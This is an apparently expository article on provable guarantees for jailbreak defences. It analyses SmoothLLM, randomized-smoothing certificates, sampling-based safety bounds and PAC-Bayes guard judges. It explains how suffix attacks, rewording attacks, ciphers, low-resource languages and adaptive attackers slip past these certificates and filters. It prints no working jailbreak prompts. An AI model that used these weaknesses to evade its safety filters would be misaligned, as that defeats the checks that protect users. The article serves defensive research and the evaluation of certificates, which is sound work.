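With N = 10, the vote is safe if at least five responses are. If each copy is safe with probability 0.9, the vote is safe about 99.985% of the time. Suppose instead that the attacker has reworded the request in ordinary English, so that a few typing errors make little difference, and each copy is safe with probability only 0.2. The vote is then safe about 3.3% of the time. Using more copies makes the result worse here, because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. With N = 20, the vote is safe only about 0.3% of the time.

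The value of k also has a large effect on α. In the experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If SmoothLLM alters 5% of the characters, α is about 98.6% for k = 2 but only about 0.8% for k = 8. The defender can compensate by altering more characters, but has to know roughly how brittle the attack is, which depends on the attack the attacker chooses.

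The measured results are consistent with this. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at random. It was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until the target answers. PAIR's success rate fell by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

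Even against suffixes, the protection may be weaker than these figures suggest. Robey and colleagues also tried an attack designed for SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues later optimised 20-token suffixes against the whole defended system, and SmoothLLM then refused only 62% to 68% of 50 harmful requests on three open models. They suspect that the true worst-case refusal rate is lower still, because the randomness obstructs the attacker's search without removing the harmful suffixes. However, they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which can include a model's remark that a heavily altered prompt consists of unrelated words.

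SmoothLLM also reduces accuracy on ordinary questions. With 20 copies of the prompt and 5% of the characters altered in each, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### A less strict assumption

Real suffixes lose their effect gradually rather than at a sharp threshold. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that attack success fell roughly exponentially as more characters were altered, then levelled off above zero. They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, called (k, ε)-unstable, under which at most a share ε of the altered copies with at least k changed suffix characters still produce a harmful response. The probability α is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that k or more suffix characters change, and the binomial formula stays the same.

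In the worked example, an organisation runs Llama 2, wants a safe vote at least 95% of the time against GCG, and accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve for randomly replaced characters is 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which drops below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 altered characters, α is then at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives a probability of a safe vote of over 99.99%, which exceeds the 95% target.

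That last figure is correct only if every suffix has the same 5% success rate, but the experiment measured an average over many suffixes. If 95% of suffixes failed in every altered copy and the other 5% survived in every one, the average would still be 5%, but the vote would go wrong for one suffix in twenty, however many copies the defender made. The floor of 1.3% in the fitted curve could come from a few prompts that survive in this way, or from errors by the judge. An organisation that relied on this certificate would need to know how much success rates vary between suffixes.

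The value of ε is also specific to the attack that the testers measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR would require a higher k for the same ε, and that their fitted curves may not hold for other models and attacks. They assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and they leave changes of meaning to future work.

### Certificates that make no assumption about the attack

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption of brittleness and return to the kind of guarantee used for images, which covers every prompt within a stated distance of the original. They certify a detector that scores each prompt's harm from 0 to 1. The smoothed score is the average score over randomly altered copies of the prompt, and the system flags the prompt when this average reaches a threshold τ.

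In one version, each token has a probability β of being replaced by a blank. If an attacker has changed d tokens, the original and attacked prompts look identical whenever all d are blank, which happens with probability βᵈ. Nothing is known about the other copies, so the proof assumes the worst about them. If the smoothed score of the original request was p, the attacked prompt scores at least p − (1 − βᵈ).

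With β at 0.1 and a perfect p of 1, this bound falls from 0.1 for one changed token to 0.01 for two and 0.0001 for four. Chen and colleagues therefore set τ at 0.000046, so that the system would flag a prompt if the detector flagged about one in 22,000 of its altered copies. When they recalculated with τ at 0.1, the average certified distance fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless benchmark prompts, and they acknowledge that this does not give an independent estimate of its false-alarm rate.

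On 50 harmful requests, the certificates covered an average of one to two changed tokens, depending on the model. For single-character changes made as in SmoothLLM, they covered between 2.25 and 3.84 changes. Each certificate took a million random copies.

A better proof would not add much for requests this short. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that one must remove about three tokens on average before a request stops being harmful, so a detector that judged every prompt correctly could keep the same verdict only up to a distance of about two. A better proof could add more for longer prompts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, while the best certificate reached only 6.84.

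In February 2026, Cheng, Yang and colleagues reported much larger certified distances in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They remove a fixed share of the user's tokens at random from each copy of the prompt, ask a classifier whether to refuse, and take a majority vote. They also fine-tune the model to cope with the missing words. The certificate assumes that the attacker can change a limited number of the user's tokens but not the surrounding template. When 70% of the tokens are kept, they report an average certified distance of 14.6 tokens against GCG and 94.1% accuracy on ordinary questions.

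The certified distance does not follow from the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The proof requires the winning side's share of the vote to exceed the loser's by more than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem and the algorithm require only 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. If the defence keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker changes one, ρ is 0.3. The proof then requires a margin above 1.4, but no margin can exceed 1, so it certifies nothing at this setting. A single word could indeed decide the vote, because a classifier that answers "comply" whenever it sees that word would do so in 70% of the copies.

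The reported distance does not follow even from the theorem's mistaken condition. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, that condition could certify at most seven changed tokens when the defence keeps 70%. The text and the tables also disagree in places. For example, the text gives SmoothLLM a certified accuracy of 37.8% for one changed token, but the table gives 72.1% for one and 37.8% for three. The measured fall in GCG's success rate, from 84.2% to 1.2%, does not depend on the theorem, so it may well be a valid test result.

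### How out-of-distribution attacks differ from small perturbations

The question "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" has 45 characters, 34 of them letters. Shifting each letter three places in the alphabet changes all 34 but preserves the meaning for any model that can read the cipher. Replacing "stop sign" with "dead tree" makes the question harmless and changes only eight characters. Measured by the number of characters changed, the harmless question is therefore much closer to the original than the encoded jailbreak is. For short requests with changes allowed anywhere in the prompt, the certificates that Chen and colleagues computed covered changes to fewer than four characters on average, too few to include either altered question.

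A perturbation guarantee starts from a clean prompt x that the system is known to handle correctly and extends that result to prompts close to x. An out-of-distribution attack need not be close to any clean prompt. An attacker who writes a poem or a long role-play from scratch has not altered any prompt the defender has checked. The defender could instead compute a certificate around each prompt as it arrives, but this would only establish that the system treats similar prompts the same way. If the system reliably mistakes an encoded request for a harmless one, the certificate would show that it makes the same mistake on similar prompts.

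Requiring safe output also differs from requiring an unchanged label, because many different responses are safe. A guarantee of constant behaviour is therefore stricter than necessary, since a refusal may become a warning or a polite question and still be safe. Such a guarantee is wrong when a small edit makes a harmful request harmless, or the reverse, because the response should then change.

Many of these attacks also transfer between models. In 2023, for example, the same encodings worked on both GPT-4 and Claude. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports a transfer rate of up to 62.6% between open models, although this was for attacks on models that grade other models' answers. Machine-optimised strings can transfer too, so the two kinds of attack differ only in degree in this respect. A valid perturbation guarantee covers every prompt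 in its set, regardless of where the attacker found it. Outside the set, transfer lets an attacker develop a prompt on one model and use it on another, without sending the target the many failed attempts that might have revealed the attack.

SmoothLLM and similar defences may still stop some out-of-distribution attacks. For example, random character changes could well garble a Base64 request until the model cannot decode it. But this would need to be tested, because k-instability is defined for a suffix attached to a readable request.

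### A theorem that excludes jailbreaks

Maloyan's work, a PhD thesis from October 2026, makes the limits of such guarantees explicit. It considers a system h that always gives the same output for the same input. The robustness of h, written R, is the share of inputs, drawn from a fixed distribution, whose output stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of a chosen size. The vulnerability V is the probability that an attack produces a forbidden output. The theorem states that V ≤ 1 − R, under three conditions:

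- The system never gives a forbidden output on an unaltered input.
- Every attacked input stays within the neighbourhood of the original.
- An attack can succeed only by changing the output.

A successful attack changes the output while keeping the input within the neighbourhood, so it can only work on inputs whose output varies within their neighbourhood. These make up a share 1 − R of all inputs. If R is 97%, attacks of this kind succeed at most 3% of the time. If the system also gives forbidden outputs on 1% of unaltered inputs, the limit rises to 4%.

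The second condition matters most. Maloyan states that the bound does not cover jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, because these attacks leave the neighbourhood. Whether they do depends on the specific attack. A short suffix might stay inside a neighbourhood that allows added text, but a translation or a cipher would fall outside any neighbourhood that permits only a few edits.

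For attacks that leave the neighbourhood, Maloyan's thesis relates V to 1 − R with a curve whose parameters are fitted to a sample of attacks. Maloyan calls the relationship a hypothesis and notes that the parameters may differ between models and attacks. The curve is therefore a forecast based on known attacks and gives no protection against unfamiliar kinds.

The bound is hard to use even for small changes, because R depends on the worst input in each neighbourhood. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful neighbour exists, so testing can only overestimate R, which makes the limit on V too low. A usable figure has to come from a certificate such as that of Chen and colleagues, which covers a distance of one or two tokens.

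### Would a larger perturbation set help?

The set of prompts could be larger, or could group prompts by meaning rather than spelling. Robey and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the copies instead of altering their characters, and Chen and colleagues think future certificates may need a measure of distance closer to meaning. Image recognition offers a precedent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes work on "models of natural variation", which represent changes that a norm describes poorly, and on certifying classifiers against real-world shifts.

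A proof about a larger set of prompts requires a rule for deciding which prompts belong to it. Such a rule is feasible for common encodings. A defender could decode every incoming prompt from Base64, Morse code and each of the 25 shifts of the alphabet, then run a filter on all the results. The guarantee would be as good as the filter is on plain English. It would not cover a cipher that the attacker invents and explains in the prompt, and combinations of the listed techniques would quickly multiply the number of versions to check.

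Translation is harder, because one request has many correct translations into Zulu and no short rule generates them all. If the set is "every prompt with the same meaning", another language model would probably have to judge meaning in practice. The certificate would then depend on that model interpreting unfamiliar prompts correctly, which is much of what the defender wanted to establish.

The proof for smoothing by Chen and colleagues also requires comparing how probable each altered copy is starting from the original prompt and from the attacked one. These probabilities are easy to write down for random blanks but much harder to work with when the alterations depend on the prompt's content, as paraphrases do. Chen and colleagues describe practical certificates for such noise as an open problem.

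Enlarging a set defined by the number of edits also makes the system less useful. A detector that must flag everything within two words of the stop-sign question has to flag the question about the dead tree too. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case for suffixes, in which the noise erases everything after a fixed opening. The certified distance becomes infinite, but only because the detector ignores all text after the opening, including any addition that makes the request harmless.

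Cheng and colleagues measured how accuracy falls as the defence removes more tokens, and their results do not depend on their theorem. When the defence kept 90% of the tokens, Llama 3 scored 68.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When it kept 10%, the score was 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Under the condition that their proof supports, even keeping only 10% could certify at most six changed tokens. A set based on meaning would leave out the question about the dead tree and might avoid much of this loss of accuracy, but false alarms would then depend on how well some model judges the meaning of unfamiliar text.

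## Checking a guarantee that holds over a distribution of prompts

A distributional guarantee does not require a measure of distance between prompts. It can cover poems, ciphers and role play, as long as testers have a way of drawing them at random. However, it permits a small share of failures, and it holds only for the certified distribution P. The procedure has four steps:

1. The testers fix P.
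2. They draw n prompts independently from P and send each one to the system.
3. They count the failures, using a judge they chose beforehand.
4. They compute an upper bound on P(F), the probability of a failure.

### From a clean sample to an upper bound

Suppose the true value of P(F) is θ. Each draw avoids a failure with probability 1 − θ, so all n draws avoid one with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of θ at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

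(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If P(F) is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the probability of a clean sample of n prompts is below 5%. Testers who claim after a clean sample that P(F) is at most this bound therefore have at most a 5% chance of making a false claim, whatever the true value of P(F).

The invented company had no failures in 3,000 draws. Its bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%, so it can state with 95% confidence that at most about one in 1,000 requests drawn from its pool gets a harmful answer. For n draws with no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The company would need ten times as many prompts to get a bound ten times lower, so ruling out very rare failures by sampling takes a very large number of prompts.

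The formula depends only on the number of prompts and the confidence level. If a model has no failures on 3,000 prompts, the bound is 0.1% whether the prompts are crude requests or ingenious jailbreaks, although the result for jailbreaks would be far more reassuring.

When some prompts cause failures, the bound is the value of θ at which that many failures or fewer would occur 5% of the time. One failure in 3,000 raises the company's bound to about 0.16%, and three raise it to about 0.26%. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934, and most of the recent certificates for language models use it.

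Many researchers report a two-sided interval, which also has a lower limit and splits the 5% between the two ends. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. The upper limit after a clean sample is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.12% for the company's data. Both figures are correct, but someone comparing two certificates should check that they use the same version.

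### What the testers drew at random

The Clopper–Pearson formula applies to any series of independent trials with two possible outcomes. The trials need not be different prompts, so two certificates with the same percentage can describe quite different risks.

Nazeri and colleagues sample a model's responses to a single fixed prompt and bound the probability that a response to that prompt is harmful. In two experiments, they asked for the ingredients of an explosive and let the model generate about 1,000 tokens in total. No sampled response was harmful. The upper bounds on that probability were between 24.7% and 28.4% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and between 3.8% and 5.2% for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

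Llama was not necessarily the safer model. After 12 clean responses the formula gives 26.4%, the most common limit for Phi-4, and after 95 it gives 3.8%. Llama presumably gave shorter responses, so more of them fitted into the budget. A larger budget would lower both limits, but each would still apply to only one prompt. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. Their main contribution is a search for improbable harmful responses, which gives a lower bound on the same probability.

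*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) handles the randomness of the responses without sampling them. Its program builds a tree of possible responses to a prompt, in which each branch adds one token. At each step, the program takes the most probable response it has not yet processed. It tests the response for harm if it is complete, and otherwise gets the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose the responses found safe so far have a total probability of 60% and those found harmful have 15%. The probability of a safe response must then be between 60% and 85%. This range needs no confidence level because the program has added up the model's own probabilities.

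The researchers call a prompt risky if the probability of a safe response is below 90%. They drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with an adversarial system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. They then used the Clopper–Pearson method to estimate the share of P that is risky. The table gives the lower limits on this share at 95% confidence for five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

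| Task | What counts as a violation | Share of prompts that are risky |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The response contains an address from a collection of leaked company emails | At least 42% for every model |
| Secure code | The code matches a rule for insecure code | At least 46% for Llama 3.3 70B and at least 27% for the other four |
| Toxicity | A classifier scores the text as toxic | At least 14% and 26% for two Qwen3 models, and at least 83% to 90% for the other three |

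The paper's introduction gives the 42% figure for all three tasks, but the detailed results support it only for privacy.

These are lower limits on the share of risky prompts, so they can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. An upper limit would have to treat every prompt the program left undecided as risky. For toxicity, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 undecided. Adding the undecided prompts to the risky ones gives 158 out of 300, and an upper limit of about 58%. The true share for this model could be anywhere from 14% to 58%. Even a prompt in the safe group may lead to a violation up to 10% of the time.

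The prompts came from only 50 base requests for privacy and toxicity and 32 for code, each combined with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts. P covers only these combinations, so the limits do not extend to a new request. The program also needs the model's token probabilities. It looked only at responses of up to 16 or 32 tokens, so a model that starts with a polite sentence and then gives harmful instructions could pass.

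*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses an earlier step, defining P. Lumos is a programming language in which a tester writes the rule for drawing prompts, so that other people can read and change it. One program starts with a network of harmful questions, linked when their meanings are close. It picks a random path through the network and asks the questions along it in order. Each draw is then a whole conversation, and the certificate bounds the probability that a harmful response occurs anywhere in it. Testers can also write programs that add randomly chosen jailbreaks to a question.

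Independence is easier to defend in such a test because the program makes a new draw for every conversation. But P still contains only what the programmer put into the network and the templates. In this example, the questions also follow a path, whereas a human attacker would adapt them to the model's answers.

Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER to test whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reveals private email addresses. They report with 95% confidence that it has at least a 24% chance of doing so under adversarial prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues' 42% figure for privacy is the share of prompts that each have more than a 10% chance of causing a leak, which guarantees an average chance of only 4.2% over all prompts. If the 24% is an average over prompts, as the wording suggests, it is the more serious finding despite being the smaller number.

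### Who decides what counts as harmful

The company's 0.1% assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge recognises only a share s of the harmful answers, a clean sample bounds s × P(F) at 0.1%, so the bound on P(F) is 0.1% divided by s. That is 0.2% if the judge catches half of the harmful answers, and 5% if it catches 2% of them. The correction is largest for answers the judge reads badly, such as those in a cipher or a low-resource language.

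Published certificates often use quite crude judges. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained any of a few listed words. This rule would flag a refusal that mentions one of the listed chemicals and miss useful instructions that avoid the words. The prompts in BEAVER's privacy test show the model five names with their email addresses, all from the same domain as the target's address. A model could therefore guess the right address by copying the pattern, without having memorised anything private.

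A guard model can judge meaning better than a word list can, but the guarantee then depends on the guard's scores. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) define the risk of a response as 1 minus a guard model's score for the label "safe". The guard checks each claim as the language model writes it, and the language model rewrites any claim the guard flags. The researchers run this system on a calibration sample and use the average risk in the sample to compute an upper bound on the system's risk. If that average were exactly zero, one of their two formulas would reduce to the clean-sample formula above.

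The theorem's formulas bound the average risk across responses, although its wording suggests a bound on the risk of each response. Suppose the guard gives 10% of responses a risk of 1 and the rest a risk of 0. A bound slightly above 0.1 is correct for the average, but one response in ten exceeds it.

A more serious problem is that the same guard both corrects the responses and measures the remaining risk. If it mistakes harmful instructions in cipher for harmless text, the system leaves them in and the certificate counts them as safe. Testers could reduce this problem by having people, or at least a different model, label the calibration responses. Kang and colleagues' certificate does not require this, so a buyer would have to ask whether the testers had done it.

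### Certifying a system after choosing or tuning it

The clean-sample formula applies only if the testers fixed the system before they drew the sample. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a filter, each with a true failure rate slightly above 0.1%, and tests each on a fresh sample of 3,000 prompts. Each version has nearly a 5% chance of a clean sample, so the chance that at least one version passes is about 64%. If the developer releases that version with a certificate that its failure rate is at most 0.1%, the certificate is false.

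*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this kind of selection. It turns a general-purpose language model into a filter with a system prompt telling it to block or allow each input, then searches for a system prompt that lets through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit. Its bounds hold with 90% confidence rather than the more usual 95%.

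One of their two methods generates 20 candidate prompts using training data and tests them all on a separate certification sample. It divides the permitted 10% chance of error by 20, so each candidate has to pass at a confidence level of 99.5%. The correction makes a large difference when the sample is small. In one of their datasets, which had 149 attacks for certification, a candidate could miss at most five and still be certified to miss no more than 10% of attacks, while a single prompt written in advance could miss nine.

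This method failed to certify any candidate in four of 12 settings for detecting prompt injection. The other method, which succeeded in all 12, repeatedly rewrites the system prompt based on earlier results, which would normally invalidate the certification sample. To prevent this, the search uses the sample only through a procedure that limits how much information each test reveals.

On test data, none of the selected filters for prompt injection missed more attacks than its limit allowed. With GPT-5.4 mini as the filter and a limit of 10%, the rewriting method missed 1% of attacks hidden in documents and let through 78% of harmless inputs. With a limit of 30%, it missed 18% and let through 89%. These guarantees are modest, since a filter that meets the 30% limit may still miss nearly a third of attacks.

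Jawad and colleagues also made 50 new splits of one dataset and repeated the search on each. They obtained 49 certified filters at a limit of 20% and 50 at a limit of 30%. All of them stayed within their limits on the test data, although 90% confidence would allow a few to exceed them. The test inputs came from the same dataset as the certification inputs, so the result supports the mathematics but provides no evidence about new kinds of attack.

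### PAC-Bayes bounds

Dividing the chance of error equally works for 20 candidates but not for fine-tuning, which effectively chooses among an astronomical number of possible models. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by dividing the chance unequally. The name combines "probably approximately correct", which describes guarantees that hold with high confidence and up to a small error, with the Bayesian idea of assigning weights before seeing the data.

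Before looking at the sample, researchers give a weight to every model that training could produce, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The smaller a model's weight, the larger the correction they must make afterwards. One natural choice is to favor models with short descriptions by halving the weight for each extra bit needed to store the description. Few models have short descriptions, so one that fits the sample well is less likely to do so by luck.

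Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to judges that label a response as safe or unsafe. They freeze an existing guard model, then train a small adjustment to it and compress that adjustment. Only the adjustment counts towards the description length, because the guard was fixed before they used the sample. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, their smallest adjustment takes only 80 bits.

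If a judge makes no errors on the n examples in the sample, their bound on its true error rate becomes

1 − e^(−c/n), where c = K + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05).

K is the description-length penalty, about 0.69 per bit plus a small overhead. The Clopper–Pearson bound for a clean sample has the same form, with c equal to ln 20, or about 3. For an 80-bit adjustment and 3,000 examples, c is about 70 and the bound is 2.3%, compared with 0.1% for a clean sample. The bound is weaker, but the developer can use all 3,000 examples for both training and certification.

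Without compression, the bound is uninformative. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled prompts and responses, LoRA, the ordinary way of making small adjustments, produced descriptions of 0.8 to 28 million bits, and the bound on the error rate was 100%. The compact adjustments lowered the bound to between 16.9% and 22.6% for the five guard models, but raised the error rate on test data by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. With so many examples, an 80-bit description adds almost nothing to the bound, so most of what remains reflects errors that the guard models actually make.

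The certified error rate measures the judge's errors, not the model's, and it counts missed harm and false alarms together. If only 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe has an error rate of 2%. A developer who wants to know how much harm the judge misses needs a separate bound, such as the one Jawad and colleagues compute from attacks alone.

The guard models also may not have been independent of the samples. All four datasets are public, and the bound is invalid for a guard that was trained on the same examples. Lamb and colleagues write that they are "not aware of" the datasets being part of the guards' training data, which is weaker than knowing that the datasets were excluded.

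### What the two 2026 papers exclude

Lamb and colleagues do not restrict what P contains, so it may include jailbreaks and long conversations. They obtained informative bounds on Egida, a set of jailbreak attempts against safety-trained models, with only 792 examples. Their guarantee does not cover changes to P after certification. In their setting, P depends on the prompts, the model that answers them, and the model's system prompt and text-generation settings. If any of these changes, the developer has to label a new sample and compute the bound again.

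Including jailbreaks in P is therefore worthwhile, but the guarantee then covers only attempts like those in the sample, occurring in the same proportions.

Jawad and colleagues state that a shift in the mix of attacks, the users or the model used as the filter can invalidate their certificate. The mix of attacks made a large difference in their own results, where GPT-4o mini, with the same simple system prompt, missed 60% of attacks hidden in documents but only 29% in a dataset of direct attacks.

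They also exclude attackers who adapt to the filter. In a separate test, the researchers made up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 attacks and counted an attack as successful if the filter allowed any version. A filter certified at 10% allowed at most two of the 30 attacks, while an uncertified filter whose system prompt came from an ordinary optimiser allowed 80%. This is encouraging, but the researchers prepared the same versions for every filter in advance, whereas a real attacker could adjust each new version based on which earlier ones the filter blocked. The paper describes the test as a diagnostic rather than part of the guarantee.

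### A checklist for reading a certificate

Someone who has to rely on a distributional guarantee should be able to answer these questions from its documentation:

- What is P? The company's 0.1% applies to its own pool of requests and need not hold for an attacker who writes in Zulu.
- Who drew the sample, and when? The testers should have drawn it independently, after the last change to the system. If the developer used the same prompts for training or to choose between versions, the bound needs a correction.
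- What counts as a failure? The documentation should name the judge and report how often it misses harmful answers, preferably for unusual forms as well as plain English. It should also state whether the bound is on harmful answers, missed attacks or a judge's errors.
- What is the confidence level? The company has 95% confidence from a one-sided bound. At 99%, the same clean sample would give 0.15%.
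- What may change after certification? A new model version or system prompt calls for a new test, and so may a new setting for randomness. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt produced no harmful responses at a lower setting and four at a higher one.

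## Working out what the guarantee implies when an attacker chooses the prompt

The company's certificate limits P(F), the failure rate on prompts drawn from its pool, but an attacker does not have to draw from the pool. Let Q be the probability distribution of the prompts the attacker sends. The chance that an attack works is then Q(F), which can be anything from 0 to 1 even when P(F) is small. An attacker who knows a single prompt in F can send it every time, which makes Q(F) equal to 1 however rare the prompt is under P.

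In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini similarly argues that models such as GPT-4 look aligned on natural inputs, meaning that they behave as intended, but that people want alignment in the worst case. The implications of a distributional guarantee for chosen inputs depend on how much Q differs from P.

### An attack that the company's sample misses

Suppose that one request in 100,000 in the company's pool is in Zulu. The assistant answers every Zulu request and refuses everything else. If A is the set of Zulu requests, then P(A) = 0.00001, and three things are true at once:

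- The 3,000 test prompts contain no Zulu with probability 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%, so the company will almost certainly see a clean sample.
- P(F) is 0.00001, a hundred times lower than the certified limit of 0.1%, so the certificate is correct with plenty to spare.
- An attacker who writes only in Zulu succeeds every time.

The company could try to rule this out with a larger sample. The failure rate on Zulu requests is at most P(F)/P(A), so getting it below 1% requires showing that P(F) is at most 0.0000001. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 30 million prompts without a failure. Only about 300 of them would be in Zulu, and the rest would provide no information about Zulu. The company could get the same 1% limit by sampling 300 Zulu requests directly, again without a failure. This would be easy, but only a company that had thought of Zulu would do it.

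### How far the bound carries over to another distribution

Three standard formulas turn a limit on P(F) into a limit on Q(F), each using a different measure of how much Q differs from P. In all three, δ is the certified limit on P(F), and the resulting limit on Q(F) holds with the same confidence as the original certificate.

**Largest ratio.** For each prompt x, let r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which mathematicians write as dQ/dP. This is how many times more often the attacker sends x than the testers would draw it. If r(x) is never greater than M, then

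Q(F) = Σ r(x) · P(x) ≤ M · Σ P(x) = M · P(F) ≤ M · δ,

where both sums run over the prompts in F.

The **total variation distance** TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of prompts. F is one such set, so Q(F) ≤ δ + TV(P, Q). Some papers define this distance differently. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025), for instance, defines it as the sum of the absolute differences over all inputs, which is twice as large.

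**Chi-squared divergence.** This is the average of (r(x) − 1)² over prompts drawn from P, written χ²(Q‖P). It grows quickly when a few prompts become far more common. The average of r(x)² under P is 1 + χ²(Q‖P), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

Q(F) ≤ √(δ · (1 + χ²(Q‖P))).

*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) derives inequalities for the last two measures, among others.

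A bound on Q(F) is vacuous once it reaches 100%, because no probability can be higher. The formulas also work in reverse, to calculate how large a shift a guarantee can survive. For the company's δ of 0.1%, the largest permitted shifts are:

| Measure of the shift | To keep Q(F) at or below 1% | To keep Q(F) at or below 10% | Bound becomes vacuous at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
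| Total variation distance | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.999 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Formula too loose | 9 | 999 |

The chi-squared formula gives 3.2% even when Q and P are identical, so it can never establish a limit of 1% from this certificate.

The best formula depends on the kind of shift. If customers start sending requests from only half of the pool, no request becomes more than twice as common, so the ratio formula limits the failure rate to 0.2%. The total variation distance is 0.5, so its formula gives a useless limit of 50.1%. The chi-squared formula gives 4.5%. If instead 99% of prompts still come from P and 1% are Zulu requests, Zulu becomes about 1,000 times more common, so the ratio formula gives no useful limit. The total variation distance is only 0.01, so its formula gives a limit of 1.1%. The chi-squared formula gives 10.5%.

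That 1.1% is an average over all the prompts the assistant receives. It may help the company estimate how many harmful answers the assistant will give, but the people who write in Zulu still succeed every time.

If an attacker sends only Zulu requests, in the same proportions as in the pool, the largest ratio is 100,000, the total variation distance is 0.99999 and the chi-squared divergence is 99,999. All three formulas then give upper bounds of at least 100%, which rule nothing out. A tighter certificate from the company would not help, because even when δ equals the true P(F) of 0.00001, each formula gives exactly 100%, which is the attacker's actual success rate.

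Researchers often report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, instead of total variation. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) converts it to a bound on total variation using Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. For the Zulu attacker this bound is 2.4, which doesn't help because total variation distance can't exceed 1 anyway.

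The ratio is infinite if Q includes any prompt that P leaves out. A lemma in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by splitting the prompts at a threshold t. In the notation used here, it becomes

Q(F) ≤ Q(r > t) + t · δ,

where Q(r > t) is the probability that the attacker sends a prompt whose ratio exceeds t. The formula treats all of those prompts as failures. If 2% of incoming prompts are of a kind missing from the pool, and the rest are at most five times more common than in the pool, the limit is 2% + 0.5%, or 2.5%.

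These formulas help when a company's ordinary customers change, because the company can compare recent prompts with the pool and estimate the shift. But an attacker can choose Q after the company publishes its certificate, so the company cannot use past logs to bound the ratio.

### Rare prompts, missing prompts and adaptive attackers

A correct certificate can fail to protect against an attack for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

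If the attack is rare under P, as Zulu is in the example, sampling can in principle detect it, and a tester who knows about it can oversample it.

The attack may be missing from P altogether. If the pool contains no requests in a certain cipher, the failure rate on that cipher could be 0% or 100% without changing P(F). No sample from P, however large, can distinguish the two cases, so the company would have to change P to tell them apart.

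Strictly speaking, this applies to nearly every new prompt. P assigns equal probability to the requests in a fixed pool, so it assigns none to an ordinary English request written tomorrow. To say anything about that request, the company must assume that new requests of a familiar kind fail about as often as the pooled ones. That assumption is reasonable for plain English questions from similar customers, but much less so for an attacker's prompts, because the attacker selects wordings for their unusual effect.

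Finally, the attacker may adapt to the model. Q then depends on F, so the problem remains even if the testers included plenty of every kind of attack. Suppose the true P(F) is 0.1% and the failures have no recognisable feature in common. Someone who tries prompts drawn from P will find a failure after 1,000 attempts on average. If the assistant always responds to the same prompt in the same way, as in the example, that person can reuse the prompt indefinitely or publish it. The attacker needs to search only once, whereas the certificate weights the failing prompt by its tiny probability under P. A company can patch a prompt after discovering it, but that changes F and so requires a new certificate.

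### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who only draws prompts from P can improve their chance of success by trying repeatedly. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, then 1,000 independent draws from P include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 3,000 draws, the probability is about 95%. The company's certificate relies on the same calculation, so a sample large enough to almost certainly expose a failure rate of 0.1% would also almost certainly give an attacker a harmful answer.

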